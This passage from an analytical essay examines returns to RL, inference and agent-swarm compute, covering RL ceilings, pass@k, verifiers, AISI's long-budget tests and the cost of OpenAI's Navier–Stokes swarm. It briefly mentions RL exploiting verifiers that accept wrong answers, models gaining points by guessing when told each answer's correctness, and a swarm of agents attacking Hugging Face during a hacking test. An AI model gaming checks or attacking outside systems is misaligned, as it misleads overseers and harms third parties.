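The best split of compute between pre-training and RL shifts toward RL as the budget grows. For the 20-million-weight model, the RL share that gave the best results rose from 5% to 32%. Starting RL earlier on a weak base model did not make up for the missing pre-training. Shen and colleagues used the joint law to search across model sizes and estimated a best RL share of about 20% for a model of 50 million weights and 28% for one of 680 million. If a budget grew tenfold while the best share moved from 20% to 28%, RL compute would have to grow 14-fold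 and pre-training compute ninefold.

Chess models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the law is less accurate when extrapolating. When the team predicted the results of its largest fitted model from the smaller ones, the typical error was 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the other sizes. But a billion-weight language model trained on mathematical text showed the same general pattern. The results also fit Pachocki's view that RL draws out abilities that come from pre-training.

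An RL ceiling measured on today's base model might not apply to the next one. But a developer who passes the old ceiling by improving the base model has also paid for pre-training, and so cannot count the whole gain as a return on RL.

### When the test runs out first

Some plateaus reflect only a test's maximum score, as Ord pointed out. For example, the larger chess models with more pre-training soon came close to their maximum on the easiest puzzles, and further RL produced little measured gain. Most of the models were still improving on harder puzzles, so a test using only the easiest ones would have shown a plateau.

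Percentage scores also make progress near the top look small. A model that improves from 98% to 99% gains only one point but makes half as many mistakes. If a business uses the model for 100-step jobs in which every step has to be right, the chance of finishing a job without a mistake rises from about 13% to 37%.

One alternative is to measure a model by how often it beats other models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) did this for small networks that learned to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They compared every pair of trained networks on the same set of levels, counted the higher score as a win, and converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Ratings rose log-linearly with compute, with each tenfold increase adding about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, a network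 with ten times the compute would win roughly four times out of five. Forecasts of the ratings remained accurate over as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, but forecasts of raw game scores did not.

This range is much longer than any tested for language models, but it has limits. Two players tie on a level when both get a perfect score, so even Elo ratings stop separating players once the levels are too easy. Zheng and colleagues also found a stretch in Craftax where the best model size fell as compute grew, and they argue against expecting scaling laws in every RL environment.

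The mathematics models with ceilings of 61% to 71% levelled off well short of a perfect score, so something other than the maximum possible score limited them.

### What the base model could already do

The base model may limit what RL can achieve. With enough attempts at a problem, it may find the answer by luck. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. They found that when k was large, base models matched or beat their RL-trained versions on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

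Liu and colleagues replied the same year with *ProRL*, in which they ran RL for much longer than usual. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported solution strategies that the base model did not have. The gains were generally largest where the base model rarely succeeded.

Cheng and colleagues have since found both patterns in a single model. The table compares Qwen3-14B-Base before and after RL training on mathematics. AIME is the mathematics competition in OpenAI's o1 charts, MATH500 is an easier set of problems, and BoxNet is a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes.

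| Test | One attempt, before and after RL | 1,024 attempts, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16%, 33% | 90%, 83% |
| AIME 2025 | 12%, 24% | 77%, 83% |
| MATH500 | 73%, 87% | 98%, 97% |
| BoxNet | 4%, 10% | 34%, 51% |

The AIME results in the last column are fragile because each competition has 30 questions and each year's change comes from just two of them. Of the two questions behind the 2024 drop, the base model had answered one correctly three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Of the two behind the 2025 rise, the RL-trained model answered one correctly only once. A model that fails every attempt may also still be able to solve the problem, since its true success rate could be as high as 0.29% after 1,024 failures.

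Some individual cases are much clearer. A different base model, Gemma 3, failed all 1,024 attempts at one BoxNet puzzle, but succeeded 749 times after RL. Even if its original success rate was 0.29%, RL raised it about 250-fold. In practice, that is a new ability, whether or not the base model already had the strategy. RL can also remove abilities. On one programming problem, Qwen succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts before RL on mathematics and programming, and in none afterwards, because all its programs ran too slowly.

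The team also looked for new methods by having another model classify the answers. They found that 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in 16 base-model answers to the same question. But 16 answers is a small sample. If the base model used an approach 5% of the time, a sample of that size would miss it about 44% of the time.

In chess, researchers can measure the probability a model gives to every move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that the model had given less than a 5% chance, but it also strengthened wrong moves. For the larger chess models, more RL did little to improve pass@16, and extra pre-training often helped more.

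Yue and colleagues seem right that much of RL's effect is to make existing reasoning more reliable, but that doesn't mean RL is close to its limit. On AIME 2024, RL on mathematics brought the model's single-attempt score to 33%. The base model scored about the same with four attempts per problem, and 90% with 1,024. Even if RL could only make the base model's occasional successes reliable, the single-attempt score could still rise from 33% towards 90%.

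Making correct answers reliable is valuable in itself, because a correct answer among 1,024 attempts is of little use to a customer who can't tell which one it is.

### Running out of things to practise on

The other possible cause of a ceiling is the supply of tasks, since RL needs problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Many current methods give the model several attempts at each problem and favour those that score above the average, so the model learns nothing when all its attempts get the same score. With 16 attempts, that happens 85% of the time for a problem that the model solves on 1% or 99% of tries.

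A model therefore uses up its training problems as it improves. Khatri and colleagues found that once a problem became easy it usually stayed easy, so they permanently dropped any problem the model solved at least 90% of the time. They did not replace the dropped problems, so more compute meant more passes over the same set of about 52,000. If each training step in the longest run used 128 problems with 16 attempts per problem, the run covered the equivalent of the full set about 18 times.

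This could account for part of the ceiling at 64.5%. Problems that were too easy had stopped contributing to training, and those that were too hard may never have contributed. The team did not test how the ceiling changes with the number of problems, and it lists training data among the factors to include in future scaling laws. Until someone runs that experiment, a plateau in performance as RL compute grows could be due to a shortage of suitable problems, which buying more chips would not fix.

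Some evidence suggests that adding new kinds of task helps. In a run that combined mathematics with programming, performance in each subject followed its own S-shaped curve, with fitted ceilings of 59.5% for mathematics and 61.5% for programming. The mathematics ceiling was 1.5 points below that of a run on mathematics alone, which is within the margin of error. The model therefore improved at programming with little loss in mathematics. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, adding 5,000 programming problems to 48,000 mathematics problems raised the AIME 2024 mathematics score reached after 200 steps from 33% to 46%.

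If developers keep adding new and harder tasks, total capability could continue to rise after each curve has flattened. A succession of S-shaped curves might look like one straight line. But progress would then depend on the supply of tasks as well as compute, and a developer who scaled only compute would see smaller and smaller gains.

Training a model in one field doesn't reliably improve it in others. After RL on mathematics, Qwen got better at programming and planning, but its score on a test of using software tools fell from 31% to 23%. In one case it made the correct request to a tool, then invented further steps in the conversation and repeated the request, which made the answer wrong. A developer who wants a model to do many kinds of office work probably needs training tasks for many of them.

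Some of those tasks are much easier for developers to produce than others. The games Starpilot and Craftax automatically generate unlimited new levels. Chess has a vast archive of games, and a program can check every move. Software repairs need a working copy of the code and tests that catch wrong answers. A legal brief or a business plan may have no automatic check, and cheaper chips don't reduce the cost of an expert's judgement. Developers can use another model as the verifier, which lets them solve part of the problem with compute, but RL will then favour whatever answers that model accepts, including wrong ones.

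## More compute on a single task

Verifiers also matter after training. A user can get a better result from a trained model by letting it produce a longer chain of thought or take more steps with tools. The user can also run the model on the same task many times independently and keep one of the answers. Either way, each task costs more, and a person or program has to recognise a good answer.

### Repeated attempts

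Suppose a model solves a task with probability p in one attempt, and the attempts are independent. All of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, 100 attempts include at least one success 63% of the time, and 300 attempts include one 95% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, 100 attempts include a success only 1% of the time, and if it is zero, more attempts don't help.

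Most tests mix questions with very different values of p. The data company Snorkel AI therefore uses a distribution of success rates, instead of a single rate, to predict the results of repeated sampling. The table shows the difference this makes on an invented test of 100 questions. It gives the average number a model would solve at least once.

| Attempts per question | 40 questions, p = 50% | 30 questions, p = 1% | 20 questions, p = 0.01% | 10 questions, p = 0 | Total |
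|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 40 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| 100 | 40 | 19 | 0.2 | 0 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 30 | 13 | 0 | 83 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 90 |

A question that the model solves on 1% of attempts will rarely be solved within 10 attempts but almost always within 1,000. The total number of questions solved rises much more evenly, because the model starts to solve harder questions as it runs out of easier ones. Repeated attempts can therefore produce a nearly log-linear curve even though no single question follows one. The curve can also rise through five tenfold increases in attempts and then stop, because the model cannot solve the last ten questions.

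An average success rate across many problems is thus a poor guide to what repetition would achieve on any one of them. In early 2026 a new database of AI attempts on Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. If p had been 1% for every problem, a few hundred attempts at each would have solved nearly all of them. But the successes clustered around easier problems, which suggests that p was fairly high for a few problems and close to zero for most.

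### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The formula gives the chance that a right answer exists somewhere among the attempts. To use that answer, a customer has to find it.

Suppose a model is right 1% of the time, and a verifier passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 100 are right, and the verifier passes all of them. It also passes about 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time. Making more attempts raises the chance of getting an accepted answer, but doesn't make that answer more likely to be right.

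If the verifier passes a share f of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right with probability p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

| Chance that one attempt is right | Accepted answer is right, f = 1% | Accepted answer is right, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

If a model is a tenth as likely to solve a task on each attempt, the user needs about ten times as many attempts and a verifier that accepts wrong answers a tenth as often. More compute can provide the extra attempts but may not provide the better verifier. On a task the model cannot do at all, a verifier with f = 1% has a 63% chance of accepting at least one wrong answer in 100 attempts, and spending more on attempts mostly raises that chance.

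Checking each answer twice helps only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. For example, a wrong program that passes a set of software tests will pass the same tests every time.

Mathematics is the most favourable case, because proof assistants (programs such as Lean that check every step of a formal proof) accept almost no wrong proofs. The remaining risk is that somebody translated the problem into Lean incorrectly.

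Without a verifier, a user can sample many answers and take the most common one, a method called majority voting. This works when the model gives the right answer more often than any other single answer, even if that is only 30% of the time. But if the model is right on 1% of attempts and makes the same mistake on 5%, more attempts only make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

Voting also wastes compute on questions where the answer is clear early on. The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* describes how Anthropic's coding agent searched for better rules about when to start, extend or abandon an attempt. On competition mathematics, one set of rules was as accurate as a vote among 64 answers, with about 70% fewer tokens. This saving is useful, but on a log-linear curve it provides about half the gain of a tenfold increase in compute, and a user gets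 it only once.

### What longer runs add

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord estimated that chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, by 28 percentage points on a set of hard competition problems, or about 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens. RL added 6 points at the same answer length. On a practice version of AIME, longer chains added 45 points and RL added 4.

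More recent models work with tools for hours on tasks that need far more tokens. The widest comparison is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The study gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the test. When a run grew too long for a model to read at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary.

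Each model ran every task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the system reported after every submission whether the answer was right, or gave a score on the medical test. In the other half, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget grew from the top of the usual published range to the team's limit. The last column converts each gain to a common rate, assuming scores rose log-linearly.

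| Test | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, expert mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench, tasks in a command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many fields | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
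| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues group TerminalBench with SWE-Bench Pro as tests with little left to gain beyond the usual budgets. SWE-Bench Pro does look nearly flat at large budgets, but the common rate suggests that TerminalBench has more to gain. Its scores rose by 1.3 points when the budget grew by only 37%, which is a fairly steep slope, though a noisy one, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

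The FrontierMath figure is fragile for a different reason. The team used only 12 problems, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

Performance on cybersecurity tests did not generally level off with more compute. All ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks needed more than 10 million tokens before any model solved them. According to AISI, extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. An agent cannot check its answer to a medical question in these ways.

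Some of the flat stretches arise because models repeat their answers. Without feedback, 94% of the FrontierMath runs and 92% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs ended because the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, at which point the team's software stopped the run. The rest used up their tokens. A larger budget would have made no difference to the runs that were stopped early, although a set-up that pushed the model towards new approaches might have.

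Newer models benefit more from a large compute budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earliest, while the later ones mostly kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues compared models on six tests and found that newer models solved more tasks on all six and were more reliable on five. Efficiency improved less consistently. Newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, but only on four of the six tests.

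Extra inference still doesn't make up for a weaker model very well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compared training and inference compute in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. It found that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to compensate. That is close to the rate of about 32 that Ord used in his estimate for a GPT generation. MIRI also found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period it studied, and that models with more training scored higher at any inference budget.

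### One long run or ten short ones

A user with a fixed budget must choose between one long run and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed their data to compare a single run with ten runs, each a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any of them solved the task.

| Test | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 tokens |
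| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million tokens |

For the HealthBench row, the team counted any answer that scored above the overall median as a success.

Splitting a compute budget into short runs works well when a task depends mostly on knowing or guessing the answer, because each new run gives the model another chance to think of it. Software repair takes many sequential steps, and a run that stops a tenth of the way through has usually produced nothing useful. Splitting the budget ten ways helps on such tasks only when a tenth of it is enough to finish the job.

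The comparison also makes the short runs look better than they are, because a customer who receives ten different medical answers, one of them good, still has to work out which one it is. On SWE-Bench Pro, software tests might identify the good answer, but the advantage there is only three points.

The newest models gain least from splitting a budget into separate short runs. At the full FrontierMath budget, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved fewer problems with ten short runs than with one long one, even though the scoring assumed a perfect verifier would pick out any correct answer among the short runs. This test had only 12 problems, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the benefit of splitting fell with model release date on all five tests. This suggests that developers have been getting better at making long runs productive. Agents that exchange findings while they work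 use the same tokens differently, since none of them has to start from nothing.

### When longer thinking makes answers worse

More thinking can also lower accuracy. McFadyen and colleagues cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) as evidence of this. Their own main curves cannot show a drop, because they count a run as solved from its first correct submission onwards, whatever the model submits later.

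In a second analysis, the team looked at runs without feedback and counted only the first submission or only the last, which is closer to what a customer would get. Scores dropped on most tests. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a correct answer and then changed it. Scores did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because a model that found a working fix kept it.

Revising can make a model's answers less accurate. Suppose that each time a model reconsiders, it corrects a wrong answer 10% of the time and spoils a right one 5% of the time. With repeated revision, its accuracy settles at 10/(10 + 5), or 67%, wherever it started. Revision therefore helps on hard questions where the model was right 40% of the time, but on easier questions where it began at 80%, the customer pays for extra rounds that lower its accuracy.

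Stopping earlier on easy questions would avoid this loss, as would keeping all the answers and choosing the best one at the end. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, having another model choose among the answers seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy on some tests. Overthinking therefore seems to be mostly a failure to recognise a good answer, and may shrink as models get better at judging their own work. The sensible amount of thinking would still differ between questions.

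On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it was not. Part of the larger gain came from guessing, since models made many short attempts and stopped when told they had succeeded. Such feedback is rarely available in practice, because few people who ask an expert question already have the answer.

### Thinking for longer than in training

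These curves may flatten because some gains stop once a model reaches the amount of compute it used on each task during training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes these gains from those that continue beyond that amount, which he calls compute extrapolation.

Suppose a developer runs RL with chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens. The trained model might use 100,000 tokens well but do no better with a million, or it might keep improving at a million tokens or more, despite never having trained at that length. Tillman thinks there is fairly good evidence that early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did not improve beyond their training length. He thinks developers began to learn how to train models that do so only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

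To measure the effect, he needs a figure for how much compute per task a model is used to. The maximum would be a poor choice, because one freak task in training could raise it ten-thousandfold while teaching the model almost nothing. He instead takes the level N at which 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used N or less. He then uses two measures:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. A model that improves up to 20 × N and no further has a ceiling of 20.
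- The slope compares the gains beyond N with those predicted by the curve below N. A slope of 1 means the old trend continues, and a slope of 0 means the curve goes flat.

For example, suppose a model scores 50% at N and had been gaining 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. The old trend predicts 70% at 100 × N. If the model scores 60% instead, its slope is 0.5, because it gained half as many points as predicted. If it also had a ceiling of 20, its score would stop rising at 20 × N, at about 56.5%, because a factor of 20 is about 1.3 tenfold increases and each adds five points.

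Whether gains continue past N affects the cost of training. If they stop at N, a developer who wants the model to use runs ten times as long has to train it on such runs, and each practice attempt then costs about ten times as much. If they continue, the developer can train on short runs and sell long ones. RL would then give a better return than a curve measured at the training length suggests, although customers would still have to pay for the longer runs.

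Tillman expects high ceilings where a model can easily check its progress, as in mathematics and cybersecurity, and lower ones where it can't. He believes many cases may have no absolute ceiling, or one between a thousand and a million times N. He also expects better ways of managing long contexts to raise both measures.

AISI's results fit this account fairly well. Most of the tests where scores kept improving had a clear signal of progress, and the oldest models levelled off first. But the results don't confirm the account, because outsiders don't know N for any of these models. If Anthropic and OpenAI trained their newer models on much longer tasks, the newer curves would keep rising even if the models didn't extrapolate. A developer could settle the question by publishing the distribution of compute per task in training alongside the inference curve.

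### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems are a hard test of what spending on a single task can achieve. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty from the 652 that were open in August 2026. Each model worked without human help and had a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the other four models solved none.

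At that budget, the whole set costs at most $20,400 per model, or about $10,200 for each of the two solutions. In August 2026, OpenAI said that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. The tokens for all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the rates for OpenAI's Sol model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*. That is about $200 per solution, roughly a fiftieth of the benchmark figure.

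The two sets of problems differ, so some of the gap may be real, but much of it probably arises because OpenAI's figure leaves out failures. It covers only the tokens that generated the ten solutions, and OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company had also tried other major problems without success. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list in advance and counted every problem on it. Their kind of figure is the relevant one for a claim about returns, because a developer also pays for the failures.

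Brown added that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem and that "it's possible to push test-time compute much further". The benchmark result is consistent with a wide range of gains from further spending. Ten independent runs by Astra at each problem would cost up to $204,000 in total. If its two successes were certain and the other 66 problems are beyond it, those runs would still solve only two problems. If each of the 68 problems had the same 2.9% chance of being solved in a single run, they would solve about 18. The earlier clustering of successes around easier problems suggests the total would be nearer the lower end, but only repeated runs can show what it would be.

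Independent runs may also be a poor use of the money. If Astra resembles the newer models in AISI's tests, a single $3,000 run could do better than ten $300 runs. In either case, a proof checker would remove the problem of choosing among the results.

### More tokens and more human time

People also do better work when they have more time, so a flattening curve is a weaker objection to AI if human curves flatten just as quickly. METR (2026) plots task score against spending for an agent and a person, with spending measured in the same units for both, such as dollars. It draws the agent's curve flattening sooner, which it considers accurate for most tasks today, though this could change. Such an agent may be much better value than a person at small budgets and worse value at large ones.

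Spending on inference can rise without agents becoming less efficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models may use more compute because they are doing bigger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them. If a model's costs grow tenfold because it now does ten-hour jobs instead of one-hour jobs, its cost relative to a person's stays the same. Rising costs are more worrying when they grow as a share of what a person would charge for the same job.

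AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises as a power law of the time a human expert needs, based on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's summary, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions.

These figures are only orders of magnitude, but they imply that token use grows faster than the time a person would need. If the round numbers are exact and a week is 40 working hours, an agent uses about 1,000 tokens per minute of human work on the shortest tasks, 17,000 on the one-hour tasks and 400,000 on the one-week tasks. Token use grows as task length to the power of about 1.8, so a task twice as long takes about 3.4 times the tokens. For people the exponent is 1 by definition, because task length is measured in human time.

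At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the agent costs $1 for the one-hour task and $1,000 for the one-week task. An expert at $50 an hour would cost $50 and $2,000. The agent's cost rises from 2% of the expert's to 50%, and on slightly longer tasks it would exceed the expert's.

Some of this steepness may come from how researchers count tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and an agent usually rereads the whole run so far at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent reads 55,000 tokens over 10 steps and 210,000 over 20, almost four times as many. Developers usually charge much less for text a model has already processed, so costs probably rise less steeply than token counts.

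Falling token prices also raise the task length at which an expert becomes cheaper than an agent. If the exponent of 1.8 held for longer tasks, a fourfold drop in price would let agents match an expert's cost on tasks about six times as long. Nobody has tested the power law on tasks that long, and an agent can match the expert only on tasks it can finish.

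## Many copies on the same problem

Agents in a swarm, unlike those in separate runs, share their findings as they work. A swarm can finish a job sooner than one copy would, and it may also solve problems that fewer copies never would. The evidence that swarms work faster is much better than the evidence that they solve more problems.

### How a swarm works

A swarm needs a way to divide the task, share findings and combine results. Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, divides software projects between planner and worker agents. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes planners that split a goal into pieces, split the pieces again and hand the smallest ones to workers. Because no agent both plans and writes code, each can devote its whole context, the text a model can take in at once, to its own part of the job. Lin suspects that this saving of context helps more than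 working in parallel does.

Other swarms have no fixed leader. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages through a shared board. According to Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, agents in that swarm became leaders almost purely because of the information they came across and shared.

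Sharing findings gets harder as a swarm grows. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to talk, and 10,000 agents form about 50 million. A message board avoids these separate conversations but gives every agent more to read. Large swarms therefore rely on groups, planners or summaries, which means an agent can miss something another agent has already found.

Combining the results takes additional work. When Cursor's worker agents edited the same file, they tended to overwrite each other's changes or abandon their own, so Cursor assigned the merging to a separate agent. Two planners sometimes independently designed the same component.

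### How much time extra copies save

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most time that dividing a job can save. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, and N copies divide the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of the work is sequential, 100 copies finish 16.8 times as fast as one. A 100-hour job then takes about six hours, with five for the sequential part and just under one for the rest. Adding more copies shortens only the time spent on the rest, so the job can never finish more than 20 times as fast as it would with one copy.

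The law does not by itself make the job more expensive, because an agent generates no tokens while it waits for another, and its chips can serve somebody else. Costs rise because agents repeat each other's work, read each other's messages and pursue approaches that another agent has already made unnecessary. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises forecasts of technological progress for estimating how much research effort the world will have, but not how much of it the world can use at once.

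Economists describe the loss with a "stepping on toes" parameter, λ. In the simplest version of the model, N copies work N^λ times as fast as one. If λ is 1, a hundred copies finish a job a hundred times as fast as one copy, with the same total work. If λ is 0.5, they finish it ten times as fast, so the job takes ten times as much total work. According to Understanding AI, Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for OpenAI's large swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is close to economists' estimates for human teams.

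| Copies | Speed-up under Amdahl's law, 5% sequential | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Speed-up if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 100 | 631 |

A real swarm faces both obstacles. The power law sets no limit on the speedup, so it probably overstates how much faster very large swarms finish any job with a sequential part. Where the law holds, a λ of 0.6 means that doubling a swarm cuts the time by about a third and uses about a third more compute.

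### When shared findings solve more

Sharing can also turn partial successes into a complete one. Suppose a proof needs three ideas, and each copy has a 1% chance of finding each one. A copy working alone finds all three about once in a million attempts. But if copies share what they find, the group can complete the proof even when each idea comes from a different copy.

| Copies | Chance that some copy finds all three ideas alone | Chance that the group has all three |
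|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1% | nearly 100% |

In this example, 1,000 cooperating copies almost always succeed, while 1,000 separate ones almost always fail. Adding another 9,000 cooperating copies helps almost nothing, because the first 1,000 have almost always found all the ideas already. If the model can't come up with one of the ideas, no number of copies will succeed.

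The example also assumes that agents recognise useful ideas, which is easiest in fields where they can check them, such as mathematics.

A single copy that kept good notes could also find all three ideas by making a few hundred attempts in sequence. The swarm only finds them sooner. To show that a swarm can solve more than a single agent, an experiment has to give the agent as much total compute as the swarm and enough time to use it. The agent might still fail because it loses track of a very long job or gets stuck on one approach.

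### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

The largest known swarm to produce a mathematical result worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had not known whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that the equations do allow this when a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

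On 1 September, OpenAI started groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them worked for about 50 hours and settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

Because of that success, OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes. It moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler result, and asked separate groups to prove or disprove that the fluid always stays smooth. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

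The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. Each of the 10,000 agents averaged 270 messages and 13 million tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were very long, the agents wrote nearly all of those tokens for their own work.

Soon after the announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay institute had not accepted it. Full acceptance of such a result often takes at least two years. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* described the problem as apparently solved. Because the proof is in Lean, mathematicians mainly still need to check that the formal statement matches the official problem.

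The controversy is about credit. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that turned out to be about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products had helped improve its models. If the data did help, some of the return on this compute came from human work that is not counted in its cost.

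### What the swarm cost

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The model was unreleased, so it had no list price. At an illustrative $30 per million output tokens, 130 billion tokens would cost $3.9 million, excluding the text the agents read. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, which would cost $9 million at the same price. The $9 million figure is a better measure of what OpenAI had to spend because it includes the failed attempts.

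Both figures are well above the $1 million prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim. The company presumably values the result more as a demonstration of its model, and outsiders cannot easily estimate what that is worth.

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence the problem needed 10,000 agents, as Understanding AI reports. He said a thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not run the comparison because swarms of that size are so expensive.

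The Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours, against up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes, but comparing the two doesn't show how much the extra agents helped. The problems were different, and for Navier–Stokes OpenAI also used a further-trained version of the model and supplied the Euler result as a starting point. Any of these differences could have mattered more than the number of agents.

Ord's range for λ gives a rough idea of what smaller swarms might have needed. The table is based on a λ of 0.6, a cost of $3.9 million for the actual run, and the assumption that a swarm of any size would eventually have found the proof.

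| Agents | Time to the proof | Compute cost | Cost of each hour saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 years | $98,000 | |
| 10 | 231 days | $250,000 | $9 |
| 100 | 58 days | $620,000 | $90 |
| 1,000 | 15 days | $1.6 million | $900 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 days | $3.9 million | $9,000 |
| 100,000 | 22 hours | $9.8 million | $90,000 |

Each time the number of agents grows tenfold, saving another hour costs ten times as much. This holds for any λ between 0 and 1, because the compute bill grows as N^(1 − λ) while the remaining time shrinks as N^(−λ). A buyer who values an hour at $1,000 would stop at roughly 1,000 agents. OpenAI may have valued speed much more, because it believed that others had already solved the problem.

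The time a buyer can save is also limited. OpenAI searched for 88 hours, then needed 17 more for the Lean proof. Even if the search had been instant, the whole 105-hour effort would have been only about six times as fast, unless extra agents could also have shortened the formalisation.

### Experiments with teams of different sizes

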